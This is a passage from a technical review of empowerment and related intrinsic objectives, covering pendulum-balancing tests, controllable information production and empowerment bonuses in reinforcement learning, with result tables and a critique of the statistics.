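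Swinging a pendulum up is a harder test than keeping it upright. A pendulum hanging at rest is already perfectly predictable, so the surprise-minimising agent would have no reason to move it. The result also depends on how strictly one defines success. The path-entropy agent of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept a pole from falling but moved it from side to side, so it would fail a test that required the pole to stand still.

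Balancing is also a kind of task that especially suits empowerment. Jung and colleagues describe their problems as survival tasks, in which a fall leaves the agent with no influence and the natural goal is to stay far from falling. They note that empowerment would not lead a pendulum to a goal at an oblique angle. Catenacci Volpi and Polani likewise write that empowerment only sometimes produces the behaviour that a natural task reward would.

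A better test would change the system so that maximising the true capacity and maximising a rival quantity lead to different states. For example, one could switch off a pendulum's motor whenever the pole is above the horizontal. Over a short horizon, the upright position would then have zero capacity, while the hanging position's capacity would be unchanged. An agent maximising a good proxy should stay in the lower half, but one whose proxy tracks height or instability would still try to reach the top.

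### Rewarding instability itself

Shah and Tiomkin provide the clearest evidence that balancing does not require maximising channel capacity. Their objective, controllable information production, sums the positive Lyapunov exponents along a planned path, so it rewards the growth of small deviations whether or not the motor can influence them.

To compute it, they work backwards from the end of the plan with

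Y_t = I + JᵀY_{t+1}J, starting from Y_T = I,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Over a long horizon, ln det Y₀ / (2T) approaches the sum of the positive exponents. In practice they use a finite horizon and update the logarithm directly, because Y itself grows exponentially. A planner then looks for the action sequence with the highest value, minus a small penalty for effort.

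They tested it on four systems that start hanging down. The last is a "gibbon", a two-dimensional humanoid fixed at the feet. The table gives the average height at the end of the run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright:

| System | Information production | Linearised empowerment | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.55 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
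| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The state-entropy objective used the same planner and failed to balance any of the systems, so the test does exclude some objectives, and the planner alone does not explain the success. The comparison with empowerment is less fair, because the empowerment controller had the same derivatives but no planner. Chung and colleagues paired empowerment with a planner, and the double pendulum was still upright at most 3% of the time. But their criterion and settings differed, so the two studies don't establish that information production is easier to maximise than empowerment.

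In another experiment, a ball controlled by the new objective stayed away from the walls of a box because each bounce halved its speed, which reduced the growth of deviations. An agent maximising empowerment also stays near the middle, but it does so because it can reach more positions from there. Like balancing tests, ball-in-box tests therefore can't reliably distinguish empowerment from other objectives, and all of Zhao and colleagues' learned estimators passed them.

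Shah and Tiomkin offer their quantity as an alternative to empowerment, not as an estimate of it, so it doesn't need to match the channel capacity for their purposes. It may be the better choice for making a robot get up, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of how much influence the robot has.

### Empowerment as a reward in reinforcement learning

Learning agents can use empowerment as a bonus on top of rare task rewards. Massari and colleagues trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and a second that also received the action. Their bonus was the first network's error minus the second's. If knowing the action improves the prediction a lot, the action presumably has a large effect.

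The link to empowerment depends on three assumptions: that the two networks' internal codes are interchangeable, that their losses are similarly far from the ideal values, and that the codes keep only what helps to predict the next observation. Even if all three hold, the bonus reflects the information in the actions the agent takes, which is at most the channel capacity.

They tested it in three grid worlds that gave a reward only at the end. The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, before an agent's mean reward first reached the maximum in ten runs:

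| World | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment-inspired bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Corridor, key and ball | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Runs that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps. The improvement in the three rooms is large and statistically clear, although the novelty bonus worked faster still. In the second world, the agents did not differ significantly. In the third, the advantage over no bonus had a p-value of 0.041, but Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the plots. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Massari and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that empowerment can drive exploration. Because the prediction errors also change as the networks learn, the bonus may have worked partly by rewarding unfamiliar situations.

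Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, studied two different bonuses for simulated robots. In the first method, the control policy π is also the source distribution, and each step earns

α × task reward + β [log p(a|s′,s) − log π(a|s)],

where p is the probability of the action given what followed. They proved that this objective has unique optimal values and that an algorithm built on Blahut-Arimoto converges to them. The second method first learns a separate source distribution and then adds the resulting one-step empowerment values to the task reward.

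The first method rewards an agent for transmitting information through its own actions, and the second for being in states where it could transmit a lot. Leibfried and colleagues note that these aims can differ. If there are finitely many actions and each leads to a different next state, p is 1 and the first bonus reduces to −log π(a|s), which soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, already uses to reward random actions.

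Over ten seeds per task, both methods learned faster early on in three pendulum tasks. The first method also sped up early learning on the four-legged Ant, and the second improved SAC on Hopper and Humanoid. But the first did not consistently outperform SAC, and the second did not always improve it. Leibfried and colleagues explain that a task may reward states with low empowerment, so reward and empowerment can conflict. Their main plots show the best reward achieved so far, which hides any later decline.

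A more accurate estimate of empowerment would not remove such a conflict and could make performance worse. Measuring the effect of estimation error would require training the same agent with the exact capacity and with a proxy, using the same scale and weight for both. Small grid worlds like those of Massari and colleagues would allow this, since one can calculate one-step empowerment exactly there.
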